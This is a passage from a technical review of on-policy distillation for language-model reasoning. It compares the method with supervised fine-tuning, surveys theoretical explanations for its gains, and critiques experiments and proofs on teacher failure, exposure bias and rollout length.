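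The Qwen team had reached the opposite conclusion because OPD raised pass@64 and reinforcement learning did not. The two results are compatible. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1% to 5% per attempt, pass@64 rises from 47% to 96%, but pass@1,024 barely changes because it was already above 99.9%. The Qwen gain in pass@64 also amounts to only one problem on each exam.

Very large k is a poor test of ability because random guessing among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. A base model that catches up at that point may have reasoned correctly on a rare attempt, or it may have been lucky.

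If OPD mainly makes good reasoning more frequent, training should benefit from a wide range of problems. With the total number of rollouts fixed, Wang, Wang and colleagues got the best final accuracy from one rollout on each of many problems, rather than two or eight rollouts on fewer problems. Wang, Li and colleagues found little difference between one, four and eight rollouts per problem. Extra rollouts reduce the noise in the feedback, so noise is probably not what limits OPD.

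### Misleading feedback and answers of the wrong length

The 4-billion-parameter teacher in the table is much stronger than the 1.7-billion-parameter one but produced a slightly weaker student. To explain why, Wang, Wang and colleagues calculated the average token score, ln(T/S), in rollouts with the right answer and subtracted the average in rollouts with the wrong answer. A positive difference means that the teacher's feedback favours the student's correct rollouts. For the 4-billion-parameter teacher the difference stayed negative, so on average its feedback pushed the student away from the student's own correct solutions. For the smaller teacher the difference began negative and later became positive.

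The paper is inconsistent about how poorly the larger teacher's student did. The text describes the student as stuck near 2% on AIME 2025, but the results table lists 9.4% for plain on-policy distillation and 13.5% for a version that limits extreme scores. The larger teacher's disadvantage also depended on the student. When the released Qwen3-1.7B replaced the base model as the student, the larger teacher led to a higher score than the smaller one on AIME 2025 (37.5% versus 32.5%) and similar scores on AIME 2024 and 2026.

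Li, Zuo and colleagues ran a similar check and got a different result. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct rollout had a higher average score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. This happened 73% of the time with JustRL-1.5B, the teacher that worked, and 75% of the time with R1-Distill-7B, the teacher that failed. A teacher's feedback can therefore separate correct rollouts from incorrect ones and still fail to improve the student. Li, Zuo and colleagues suggest that the larger teacher's corrections at different tokens partly cancel out when training combines them into one update, but they have not tested this.

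The other failure Wang, Wang and colleagues describe concerns length. In some runs the student's answers grew until they hit the length limit, and in others they shrank to a short, safe opening with no solution. Accuracy collapsed in both cases, yet the average score per token kept improving. For example, a wrong solution of 1,000 tokens with a total score of −30 averages −0.03 per token. If the student adds 9,000 tokens of filler that the teacher does not penalize, the average improves to −0.003, though the solution is still wrong. Stopping early also raises the average, because the student keeps the high-scoring opening and skips the difficult steps where its score would fall.

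A student still far from its teacher can lower its average reverse KL without reasoning any better. Thinking Machines Lab called the reverse KL "unhackable", arguing that a student with a low reverse KL behaves in ways the teacher approves of. That argument holds for a student that matches the teacher closely.

Averaging may not be the only cause. The update that Wang, Wang and colleagues use scores each token separately, so it does not directly reward the student for diluting an earlier penalty. Dividing by length still weakens the correction of the original mistake, and the teacher gives little or no penalty to filler it can easily predict.

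They limit extreme scores, either by cutting them off at a fixed value or by replacing each score s with ln(1 + |s|), keeping its sign. The logarithm barely changes small scores but turns −10 into −2.4. With the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, it raised the average over the seven tests from 28.1 to 30.4. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, the fixed cut-off worked better, raising the average from 26.7 to 28.1.

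### What the failures mean for exposure bias

Training a student on prefixes it wrote itself is not enough to guarantee a gain, and the choice of teacher can decide the result. R1-Distill-1.5B began with the same prefixes under both of its teachers. It closed most of the gap to one but gained nothing from the other, which was stronger. JustRL-1.5B also practised on its own prefixes and got worse. These results count against the idea that a student's main problem is unfamiliar prefixes of its own making, because practice on those prefixes should then help with almost any competent teacher.

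*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) tested the role of the prefixes more directly by varying who wrote the training text separately from the direction of the KL, using Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on scientific, medical and arithmetic problems. Students performed well with forward KL whoever wrote the text, but with reverse KL they did better on their own text. Much of the apparent benefit of student-written prefixes may therefore come from the reverse KL that papers usually pair with them. On-policy data did help under both losses on harder versions of Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, but the advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning. The gain on harder puzzles fits exposure bias, because that is where a student should most often leave the teacher's path. The study does not cover long competition solutions, where errors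 can accumulate further.

Defenders of the exposure-bias account can reply that feedback on a student's own prefixes helps only where the student can act on it. Fu and colleagues give part of this condition: the training signal must remain informative on the prefixes the student produces. DAgger's guarantee depends on a similar condition. Reverse KL makes the condition stricter because it barely changes the probabilities of tokens that the student almost never writes.

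This explanation accounts for why SFT on the teacher's traces improves OPD afterwards, and why the 4-billion-parameter teacher became more useful once the student had more training. It fits R1-Distill-7B less well, because that teacher shares so much of the student's training that its guidance should be easy to follow. Matching the teacher's style to the student's is not enough to make the training help, either. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) had reasoning models teach themselves, giving the teacher copy extra information such as the solution. This training could make the models worse on long reasoning traces, even though teacher and student were the same model.

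Another possible explanation is that R1-Distill-7B itself suffers from exposure bias. DeepSeek trained it only on a stronger model's traces, so it had no more training than the student in continuing from a small model's mistakes. The two teachers in the DeepSeek family that helped, JustRL-1.5B and Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, were trained on their own rollouts through reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning also improved their mathematics, and these experiments cannot separate the two effects. To measure how well each teacher recovers from mistakes, one could have them all finish the same faulty student traces and count how often each reaches the right answer.

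## Why does on-policy feedback help if training on teacher solutions can suffice in theory?

Foster and colleagues proved that if a student can reproduce its teacher exactly, SFT needs no more solutions for long traces than for short ones. They also found that, in the worst case, querying the teacher on the student's own prefixes does not reduce the number of traces needed. Although these theoretical results suggest OPD should add little, the Qwen team and Thinking Machines Lab both found that it raised AIME scores with less compute than the methods they compared it with.

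Several papers from 2026 try to explain the difference. Some assume that the teacher can make mistakes, and others assume that the student is too weak to copy the teacher. SFT and OPD might also produce different students even if both worked perfectly.

### A teacher that sometimes slips

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the teacher as a noisy copy of a clean expert. At each step the teacher follows the expert with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws a token from a noise distribution. The student learns from the teacher but has to match the expert.

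Suppose that the expert always writes the same token after a given prefix. The number of recorded traces that guarantees a good student then grows in proportion to

(1 − η)^−(L+2)

In the worst case, no method that relies on recorded traces can avoid this kind of exponential growth. While η is below about 1/L, the factor is less than 3 and hardly matters. For η = 0.001, it grows rapidly after about 1,000 tokens.

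| Trace length L | Factor for η = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | about 22,000 |
| 30,000 | about 11 trillion |

The factor is roughly one divided by the chance that a trace contains no slip. Suppose two candidate students differ only in what they write at the last step of a flawless solution. A recorded trace can distinguish them only if the teacher reached that step without slipping, which happens about once in 22,000 traces of 10,000 tokens.

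With on-policy feedback, the student writes the prefix. Once it has learned the earlier steps, it can reach the last step without a mistake every time, and the teacher then gives the expert's token a probability of at least 0.999. For a deterministic expert, the corresponding factor is only about 1.002 at any length.

If the expert varies its choices, the general bound for on-policy learning grows with L², where L is the length in tokens. At 10,000 tokens, L² is 100 million, while the corresponding factor for recorded traces is about 22 million. Ignoring constants, on-policy learning has the smaller bound only above roughly 12,000 tokens.

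These results also make different assumptions about noise. The exponential growth for recorded traces occurs even if the learner knows η and the noise distribution. The L² guarantee requires that knowledge, which a developer would not have. The length-independent guarantee holds for unknown noise, but only if the expert is deterministic and the noise does not fall too often on one wrong token. Otherwise a learner could mistake the teacher's most common error for the expert's choice.

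Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks. In one, small networks were trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7 by writing out the intermediate results. They learned from either a clean teacher, which was almost always right, or a noisy teacher, which had a 20% chance of an error at each token and wrote only random tokens after its first error. With the clean teacher, most methods worked and SFT learned fastest. With the noisy teacher, SFT and standard OPD learned nothing, even after more than a million queries. Only NAIL, the group's own variant of OPD, reached perfect accuracy.

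NAIL differs from standard OPD mainly in how the student generates its rollouts. Under OPD the student samples its tokens at random, so it can make a mistake partway through a rollout, after which this teacher's feedback is useless. Under NAIL the student always picks its most probable token, which keeps more of its prefixes free of mistakes. In this task, then, training on its own prefixes helped the student only when those prefixes were correct.

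The other task used GSM8K word problems, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 teacher and a 270-million-parameter student. Sriraman and colleagues made the teacher noisy by raising its sampling temperature from 1 to 4, so that a token that had been 10,000 times as likely as another became only 10 times as likely. The teacher's accuracy fell from 59.9% to zero. At temperature 1, every on-policy method clearly beat SFT, though this may be because the student is only about a quarter of the teacher's size, rather than because of noise. At temperature 4, only NAIL with the reverse KL learned anything.

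Both noisy teachers almost never wrote a clean solution, but real teachers are much better. If every slip is fatal, the teacher solves a problem with probability (1 − η)^L, so a factor of 22,000 means that it solves one problem in 22,000. A teacher that solves 60% of its problems would have a factor of about 1.7. Real teachers may slip more often than this suggests, because they repair many of their mistakes. But a repaired trace still shows the student how to finish the solution, so the worst case is less likely to apply. Developers can also discard faulty traces by checking the final answers, as DeepSeek did, which the theory doesn't include. The noise explanation is therefore most plausible for problems that the teacher rarely solves.

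### A teacher the student cannot copy

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, attribute OPD's advantage to the student's limits. They first tested a case in which the student can certainly copy the teacher, by training a model with reinforcement learning and using the result to teach a fresh copy of the original model. They did this on Countdown, GSM8K and a harder problem set called DeepScaleR, with MATH and AIME as the tests for DeepScaleR. In each case SFT on the teacher's solutions matched the teacher, and OPD was neither more accurate nor faster.

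This result seems to conflict with the noise explanation. Sriraman and colleagues proposed that explanation partly because OPD seems to beat SFT even when the student has the same architecture as a teacher trained with reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues tested that situation and found no advantage for OPD. The two papers are compatible if such teachers make few unrepaired errors. If Zhang and colleagues' result holds more widely, SFT on JustRL-1.5B's solutions might have helped R1-Distill-1.5B as much as OPD did.

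SFT did much worse with solutions that the student was less able to reproduce. On GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter student trained on solutions from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp fell well short of its teacher, which solves over 95% of the problems, and also lost more of its earlier skills. However, Zhang and colleagues did not run OPD with the same teacher, so this comparison shows a weakness of SFT but doesn't establish that OPD would fix it.

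Their theoretical argument does compare the two. It treats a whole solution as a single choice, so errors cannot accumulate across steps. Suppose each problem has three possible solutions. The teacher almost always gives an elegant one that the student cannot produce. The student can produce the other two, one right and one wrong. The teacher gives that right one once in 1,000 attempts and never gives the wrong one. With 100 recorded teacher solutions to a problem, there is only a 10% chance that they include the one the student needs. With 1,000, the chance is 63%.

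More generally, let C be the largest ratio between the best student's probability for a solution and the teacher's, which is 1,000 here. In the worst case, the accuracy lost by any method that learns from n recorded solutions is at least of the order

C × log|Π| / n

until the loss reaches its maximum. On-policy learning can avoid this in the example. The student tries both of its solutions, and the teacher gives a probability of 0.001 to the right one and zero to the wrong one.

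The teacher's probabilities are not always a good guide. Suppose an answer is a point on a plane, every point above the horizontal axis is correct, and the teacher scatters its points around (−2, 2). One student can move the centre of its points only along the vertical axis. It gets closest to the teacher at (0, 2), where 97.7% of its points are correct. Another student can move its centre only along the diagonal line y = x. It gets closest at (0, 0), where half of its points are wrong. The teacher's points lie to the left for reasons unrelated to correctness, but imitating this makes the diagonal student lose nearly half of its accuracy.

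Zhang and colleagues split the teacher's score for a solution into α times the solution's correctness plus a remainder. If a student's average score is within ε of the best possible, its accuracy is at most (ε + δ)/α below that of a chosen reference student, where δ is an upper bound on how much more the student can gain from the remainder than the reference student does. On-policy distillation can therefore work if the teacher's preferences track correctness, or if the student can gain little from the preferences that don't.

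They checked the condition by repeating two of Li, Zuo and colleagues' pairings, with R1-Distill-1.5B as the student. The student's average on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B as the teacher, but only to 27.1% with R1-Distill-7B. The estimated bound was smaller for Skywork, as expected. But the estimate uses checkpoints from those same training runs, so it describes the outcome rather than predicting it.

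A student can also differ greatly from its teacher without losing much accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it. The total variation between their answer-length distributions alone was 30%, but their AIME scores were only 5.5 points apart. The total variation between whole traces must be at least as large, so it is a very loose guide to the accuracy lost.

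*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a student that can query the teacher on its own prefixes needs to represent only the value of each action, which is the result the teacher would expect after taking it. "Thus" and "so" have the same value, so the student does not have to learn which one the teacher prefers. When the student learns from recorded traces, representing only these values is not enough in general. In simulated control tasks, the paper's algorithm had its largest lead when the student's network was much smaller than the teacher's. Ordinary OPD does copy the teacher's preferences, so the result supports querying the teacher more than it supports OPD itself.

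### How length can mislead SFT

Length doesn't affect the example with three solutions, but it can matter to SFT when the student cannot copy the teacher. Rohatgi and colleagues measure how far a student's traces are from the teacher's using squared Hellinger distance, which is closely related to total variation. They prove that this distance can be larger for the student SFT selects than for the best available student by a factor proportional to the trace length L.

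Two hypothetical students show how this can happen. Student A matches the teacher exactly on 999 problems out of 1,000, and on the other one gives each token of the teacher's solution half the probability the teacher does. Student B matches the teacher except at one crucial step in every problem, where it gives the correct sign a probability of only 10%. If the teacher is always right and always gives that sign, student A solves at least 99.9% of the problems and student B about 10%.

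The SFT loss ranks them differently. For traces of 10,000 tokens, student A's average loss per trace exceeds the teacher's by 0.001 × 10,000 × ln 2 ≈ 6.9. Student B's exceeds it by ln 10 ≈ 2.3, so SFT selects student B. For traces of 1,000 tokens, student A's excess is 0.7, so SFT selects student A.

SFT selects student B because B is closer to the teacher in forward KL, the measure SFT minimizes. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) prove in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* that SFT comes within a constant factor of the best student's forward KL, whatever the solution length. Longer solutions can still increase the amount of data SFT needs to reach that bound.

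Rohatgi and colleagues also show that recorded traces contain enough information to avoid the factor of L. Their method, which is impractical for large models, compares pairs of candidate students on whole traces and caps how much any one trace can count. For a simple family of models, they prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can come close to removing the dependence on length.

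Querying the teacher does not always solve the problem either. The same factor of L applies to some interactive methods that train one position at a time and take the student's earlier choices into account. The proof uses a separate model for each position and an example in which the best student's error is only 2^−L, so it may reveal little about real networks. But it shows that student-written prefixes do not always remove the effect of length.

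### Different students at the end of training

When several teachers disagree, the forward KL used in SFT averages their probabilities, whereas the reverse KL usual in OPD takes their geometric mean. The teachers can be weighted differently. Di and colleagues point out that the difference between the two KLs can matter even with one teacher, because the initial student acts as a second teacher if training keeps the student near its starting point.

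Suppose a question has ten possible answers. An expert teacher with weight 0.9 gives the correct one a probability of 99% and spreads the rest evenly. A second teacher with weight 0.1 gives every answer 10%. Under forward KL, the student gives the correct answer 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 90.1%. Under reverse KL it gives 98.0%, because the second teacher's equal probabilities cancel out when the geometric mean is normalized.

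Di and colleagues suggest that this is why students forget less under OPD than under SFT. The advantage depends on the expert being confident and the other teacher being ignorant rather than badly mistaken. In this example, forward KL does better when the expert assigns the correct answer a probability below about 76%.

Over long traces, reverse KL can favour a wrong start even if the expert strongly prefers the right one. In another example, each token is either a or b, and the correct first token is a. The expert chooses a with probability 99% at the first step and, after a correct start, at every later step. After a wrong start, it gives both tokens 50%. The second teacher always gives both tokens 50%, and the expert and second teacher are again weighted 0.9 and 0.1. The forward-KL student starts correctly 94.1% of the time at any trace length, while the reverse-KL student's chance of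 starting correctly falls as traces get longer.

| Trace length | Chance that the reverse-KL student starts correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% |
| 40 | 84.5% |
| 70 | 45.6% |
| 100 | 11.4% |

The two teachers' predictions are uncertain and identical after the wrong start but differ at every step after the right one. Over enough steps, these differences outweigh the higher probability the expert gives the right start. Di and colleagues prove that the same reversal can happen no matter how small the second teacher's weight is, if the trace is long enough.

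This problem affects the whole-trace reverse KL, but the usual OPD gradient avoids it by comparing probabilities one token at a time. In this example, a student that could match the best next-token probabilities after every prefix would start correctly 98.4% of the time, whatever the length. The whole-trace problem closely resembles the future agreement bias that Strauss and colleagues found in the whole-trace gradient.

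### What reverse KL can guarantee

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, ask how much data a learner needs when the reverse KL between whole traces is the goal and the student may be unable to copy the teacher. After n traces, the guarantee has the form

reverse KL of the chosen student ≤ C₁ × (lowest reverse KL of any candidate) + C₂ × log(|Π|/δ) / n

If the teacher supplies its full next-token probabilities, the best possible constants are of the same order for student-written and teacher-written traces. Using reverse KL therefore doesn't by itself require student-written prefixes. The constants depend on how large the disagreement with the teacher can become on individual traces. That disagreement can grow with trace length L, so length may still matter even though L does not appear in the guarantee.

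The comparison is worse for OPD in its sampled-token form. In the worst case, the data needed can increase by a factor close to the vocabulary size, if the set of candidates is large enough and their probabilities can differ enough from the teacher's. Each token in a trace the teacher writes is evidence of what the teacher prefers, but the teacher's preferred token may never come up in a trace the student writes. For example, if the student never writes "Wait" after the dropped sign in the earlier equation, the feedback would not show that the teacher would have written it.

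Liu, Wei and Zimmert also show that common OPD objectives can select the wrong student even with full probabilities. Suppose there are only two candidates: a careless student that often drops the sign but then continues exactly as the teacher would, and a careful student that almost never drops it but handles the line after a dropped sign very badly. If training starts with the careless student, most rollouts contain the dropped sign, and on those rollouts the careful student can have the larger loss. When it does, training stays with the careless student, even though the careful one would almost never reach the line it handles badly.

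The remedy reduces the loss at prefixes that a candidate would rarely write itself and caps the total loss on each trace. The algorithm keeps a separate weight for every candidate, which is impossible for a large neural network. The failure may also be less severe in practice, because a network can often learn both to avoid the slip and to repair it, whereas the two candidates are fixed.

### Does OPD's advantage grow with trace length?

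Only the noisy-teacher explanation predicts that OPD's advantage over SFT will grow steadily with length, with a steep rise once L passes about 1/η. The unreachable-teacher explanation predicts an advantage even for a single choice, but gives no reason for that advantage to grow with length. Rohatgi and colleagues' result implies that SFT can get worse with length, but the same barrier applies to some interactive methods. The difference between arithmetic and geometric targets would make the whole-trace form of OPD worse on long traces but would not affect the next-token form. With full teacher probabilities, the reverse-KL guarantees favor neither data source at any length.

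The available tests slightly favour the unreachable-teacher explanation. On DeepScaleR, with DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as the student, Zhang and colleagues found no advantage for OPD when the student could copy the teacher. This is evidence against a large effect of trace length for such teachers. But neither they nor Sriraman and colleagues compared SFT with OPD while varying trace length and holding the teacher's error rate fixed, which is the comparison on which the two explanations differ most.

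## Can the teacher still help once the student's reasoning has gone wrong?

When the student's reasoning goes wrong, on-policy distillation (OPD) makes the teacher score text that may be unlike anything it would write, and the teacher's predictions may then be poor. Wang and colleagues call this problem reversed exposure bias, because the teacher now works from unfamiliar prefixes. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) call it supervision fidelity decay and argue that it gets worse as the student's text gets longer. Fu and colleagues likewise report that sampled-token scores become less reliable as rollouts drift from prefixes the teacher often visits.

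### Scores on a flawed prefix

Suppose the student, solving the equation from the first section, dropped the minus sign, reached x = −5, substituted it back and got 21 instead of 1. For simplicity, assume its next sentence can start only with "So", "Perhaps" or "Wait", and that "Wait" leads to a recheck. The table shows the probabilities that three possible teachers give these words, with the resulting scores, ln(T/S), in brackets.

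| Next token | Student | Teacher that would recheck | Teacher that is lost | Teacher that follows along |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.70 | 0.05 (−2.64) | 0.33 (−0.74) | 0.70 (0) |
| "Perhaps" | 0.20 | 0.05 (−1.39) | 0.33 (+0.51) | 0.20 (0) |
| "Wait" | 0.10 | 0.90 (+2.20) | 0.33 (+1.20) | 0.10 (0) |

A teacher that would recheck the reasoning gives useful feedback. With the sampled-token loss, however, the student opens with "So" or "Perhaps" 90% of the time and then receives only a penalty. A lost teacher gives every word the same probability, so its scores depend only on the student's probabilities. "Wait" gets +1.20 because the student rarely writes it, and any equally rare word would get the same score. A teacher that follows the student's mistaken reasoning gives no feedback that would correct it.

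The table shows that the lost teacher's feedback penalises only the student's most probable word, which contradicts Liu, Lou and colleagues' conclusion that it reinforces whatever the student already prefers. Minimising the reverse KL to a uniform teacher flattens the student's probabilities, so the student becomes less sure of everything, including the steps it had right.

### What the MOTAB curves and theorem establish

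Wang and colleagues measured reversed exposure bias using Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b as teachers and a 4-billion-parameter student. In one of their two measurements, the teacher consistently gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did. They take this as a sign that the teacher suppresses the student's text without offering positive guidance.

That gap would appear even if the student's reasoning were perfect. When a student samples from its own probabilities, its average score at any position is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so it is never positive. Some suppression is therefore built into the loss. Only an unusually large gap on flawed prefixes would indicate a problem with the teacher.

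The second measurement compares the teacher's next-token probabilities after prefixes written by the student with those after prefixes written by the teacher. The divergence grows with length, as it did for the student in the earlier test, and the comparison again lacks a control with two independent teacher solutions. Even divergence well above the level between two such solutions would show only that the teacher's predictions change after the student's text, as a good teacher's should after a mistake.

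Their Theorem 2 makes a stronger claim, that on a badly flawed prefix the teacher's distribution collapses to a uniform one. Let s be the prefix, y a possible next step of K tokens, V the vocabulary size and p the probability that the teacher would write a given text. The proof starts from the definition of conditional probability:

T(y | s) = p(s, y) / p(s)

Language models never give a token a probability of exactly zero, so the proof mixes a small uniform part, with weight λ, into the numerator:

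(1 − λ) × p(s, y) + λ × p(s) / V^K

It then sets p(s, y) to zero, assuming the teacher would never write such a flawed text. Dividing by p(s) leaves λ / V^K, which is the same for every y.

The teacher's conditional probability T(y | s) is p(s, y) / p(s). If the prefix is very unlikely, the numerator and denominator shrink together, so their ratio need not change. Suppose the teacher would write the student's prefix once in a billion attempts and would then continue with "+ 6" 90% of the time. The joint probability is 0.9 in a billion, but the conditional probability is still 90%. The proof gets a uniform distribution only by removing the teacher's preferences from the numerator, so it assumes what it sets out to show. The result is also not a probability distribution, because V^K continuations with probability λ / V^K each add up to λ instead of 1.

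A real teacher's next-token distribution after a flawed prefix is nowhere near uniform. A uniform distribution over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce gibberish, but the teachers in the tests below still finish many of the student's attempts correctly. Reversed exposure bias may still exist in a milder form, but how much it harms training has to be measured. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, ordinary top-k OPD came close to MOTAB, which they designed to avoid the bias. OPD scored 32.9% to MOTAB's 33.8% on AIME 2024, 30.4% to 31.7% on AIME 2025 and 79.2% to 79.0% on MATH-500.

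### Letting the teacher finish the student's attempt

The simplest way to test how well a teacher can continue student-written text is to cut a rollout short and let the teacher finish it. Li, Zuo and colleagues had a student answer 2,000 training problems, kept the rollouts longer than 16,000 tokens and cut each one at several points. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. This advantage shrank steadily as the prefix got longer, to 2 points after 16,000 tokens.

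Because the test keeps only long rollouts, every cut comes from the same set of attempts, so harder problems at greater lengths cannot explain the decline. But small students that write this much are often looping or stuck, so the test mostly describes attempts that were already in trouble. The teacher's usefulness may fall off less on a student's typical attempt, which is much shorter. Keeping only long rollouts also lowers the advantage at the last cut, because a rollout of 16,500 tokens has almost reached its answer by then and the teacher can change little.

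The long rollouts still matter for training because OPD computes a loss at every token. If 150 of 1,000 rollouts run to 20,000 tokens and the others average 5,000, those 150 contain about 41% of the tokens the teacher scores.

In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test without selecting for length. They cut each rollout at a fraction of its length and averaged accuracy over five sets of competition problems. R1-Distill again refers to DeepSeek's family of student models.

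| Teacher | Student that wrote the prefix | Student alone | Teacher alone | Teacher after 50% | Teacher after 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Base | 12.5 | 61.0 | 28.9 | 22.4 |
| R1-Distill-7B | R1-Distill-1.5B | 29.6 | 46.6 | 37.1 | 36.5 |

Both teachers lose much of their accuracy, but after 90% of a rollout they are still 7 to 10 points above the student. The drop to almost nothing that Li, Zuo and colleagues report may therefore come partly from their choice of rollouts, although the models and prefix lengths also differ.

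Neither experiment shows that the teacher fails because the text is unfamiliar. A long unfinished attempt is a bad sign whoever wrote it, and the teacher might do just as badly from the middle of its own failed attempts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they lack this control. Liu, Lou and colleagues included one for the teacher's confidence, measured as the probability it gives the most likely next token. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher and DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student on AIME, confidence fell as student-written prefixes grew, but stayed clearly higher on the teacher's own prefixes. That is better evidence for a reversed exposure bias, though low confidence can also mean that there are several good ways to continue.

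In the same experiment, the teacher's accuracy when finishing the student's attempts fell from about 75% after short prefixes towards 41% after long ones. The midpoint of the drop, estimated from a fitted curve, was 7,430 tokens. After OPD, the midpoint moved to 7,040 tokens and accuracy after long prefixes fell towards 23%. Liu, Lou and colleagues interpret this as a vicious circle in which poor feedback lets the student drift, which makes the feedback worse. It could also be another selection effect, because if OPD taught the student to finish easier problems sooner, the rollouts that still run long would come from harder ones.

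Finishing an attempt is also a different task from scoring it. In OPD, the teacher predicts only one token at a time along the student's text. A teacher that would correct the mistake 50 tokens later if it continued the text itself can still assign high probability to the student's next token, and the loss never includes that correction.

### Training on longer rollouts

Poor scores late in a rollout should make long rollouts worse for training. Li, Zuo and colleagues tested this by training R1-Distill-1.5B with JustRL-1.5B, the teacher that had worked well before, under six limits on rollout length. Limits of 500 and 1,000 tokens gave the student too little feedback, and limits of 3,000 and 7,000 worked best. At 10,000 and 15,000, accuracy levelled off or declined, and late in training the student's and teacher's most probable tokens suddenly overlapped much less. In the tests, the student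 could write up to 31,744 tokens regardless of the training limit.

In the 15,000-token run that collapsed, the student's entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, rose first at the end of its rollouts. The increase then moved towards the beginning as training went on. The teacher's entropy on the same text followed the same pattern. A plausible explanation is that noisy scores at late positions flatten the student's predictions there, as in the example with the lost teacher. Because the student uses the same parameters at every position, the damage would then reach earlier tokens. But the causation could run the other way, since late text that had become disordered for some other reason would also make the teacher uncertain.

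Other experiments also favour short rollouts. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) trains only on the opening part of each rollout, lengthens that part over time, and closely matches the results of training on full rollouts. In *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), students trained on the first 4,096 tokens did worse than students trained on the first 2,048, despite getting more feedback.

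*Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* (2026) reports that the teacher's scores vary widely from token to token early in a rollout, with a standard deviation of 2.08. Late in the rollout the standard deviation falls to 0.61, and the teacher's first and second choices are closer together, so the scores no longer distinguish good tokens from bad ones very well. On this account, no single cutoff suits every student, and a fixed cutoff works when it happens to keep the part of the rollout where the teacher can still tell good tokens from bad.

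These results complicate the usual case for OPD. If its purpose is to teach students to recover from an error cascade, the text after an error should be useful for training, and much of that text comes late in the reasoning. Students that do as well without training on the late text must be getting most of their benefit from early choices, perhaps by avoiding the first mistake.

### When the teacher approves of bad text

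A teacher can also fail by being too confident. Liu, Lou and colleagues found that repetitive text can inflate a teacher's confidence, the opposite of the collapse in Wang and colleagues' theorem. If the student is equally confident about the next repetition, the loss falls to almost zero where the student most needs correction.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows how a few pathological responses can ruin a training run. Before training, it ranks the student's responses by the teacher's average score and divides them into ten groups. With JustRL as the teacher, responses in the higher-scoring groups were more often correct, and none of the groups showed severe repetition. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, responses in the higher-scoring groups were less often correct, and the teacher gave high scores to rare pathological responses. Training then made those responses more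 common until the student collapsed. Larger teachers, Qwen3-8B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, produced similar failures.

Excluding the pathological responses from the updates let training recover, and a student that had first gone through a warm-up stage avoided the collapse. Some failures of on-policy distillation may therefore occur because the teacher's scores amplify the student's worst initial behaviors, not because the teacher's guidance gradually weakens over long rollouts.

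### Steering towards text the teacher understands

Liu, Lou and colleagues try to keep the student where the teacher's feedback is useful. Their method, Lookahead Group Reward, adds a second score to the usual one:

1. Find the positions where the student is uncertain about its next token. These are 15% to 25% of all tokens early in training and about 10% later.
2. At each one, take the student's eight most probable candidates.
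3. For each candidate, compute how confident the teacher would be about the token after it.
4. Subtract the average confidence of the group and divide by its standard deviation, so that only differences between candidates count.
5. Add the result to the candidate's ordinary score.

If the teacher's top next-token probability in the example would be 0.8 after "Wait" and 0.5 after "So" or "Perhaps", "Wait" gets a bonus of +1.41 and the other two get −0.71 each. The bonus can therefore favour a useful word even when the teacher's prediction at the current position gives little guidance.

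With a 7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the method raised the average over five mathematics contests and a coding test from OPD's 45.8% to 48.4%, a gain of 2.57 points. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, the same student after reinforcement learning, averaged 50.2%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter student, the gain over OPD was 1.61 points.

The largest reported gain was 4.92 points on AIME 2026, for the smaller student, trained with a limit of 39,000 tokens per rollout. The table shows how the gain depends on that limit.

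| Training limit, tokens | AIME 2026, OPD | AIME 2026, with lookahead | Average of three AIMEs, OPD | Average of three AIMEs, with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 32.9 | 27.5 | 36.4 | 33.9 |
| 9,000 | 32.1 | 34.2 | 37.2 | 38.8 |
| 16,000 | 34.2 | 33.3 | 37.4 | 38.6 |
| 39,000 | 30.0 | 34.9 | 35.1 | 39.3 |

The gain is largest at 39,000 tokens partly because OPD does worst there. A developer would choose the best limit for each method, and on that comparison the lookahead adds 0.7 points on AIME 2026, about a fifth of one problem, and 1.9 points on the three-exam average. The decline in plain OPD from 16,000 to 39,000 tokens is also only about 2 points, well within the variation that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured between runs. The direction fits supervision fidelity decay, but the scores are too noisy to confirm it. (The 34.9 is 34.92 in the original, which eight attempts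 at 30 problems cannot produce exactly, so at least a small error has crept in.)

Rewarding confidence is also risky because repetitive text raises it. When Liu, Lou and colleagues gave the bonus ten times its normal weight, the student learned to repeat itself, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 46.7% to 37.1%. They used DeepSeek's students for the main experiments because OPD was unstable with a Qwen3 reasoning model as the student, so it is unclear how widely the method applies.

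### Stopping when the student strays

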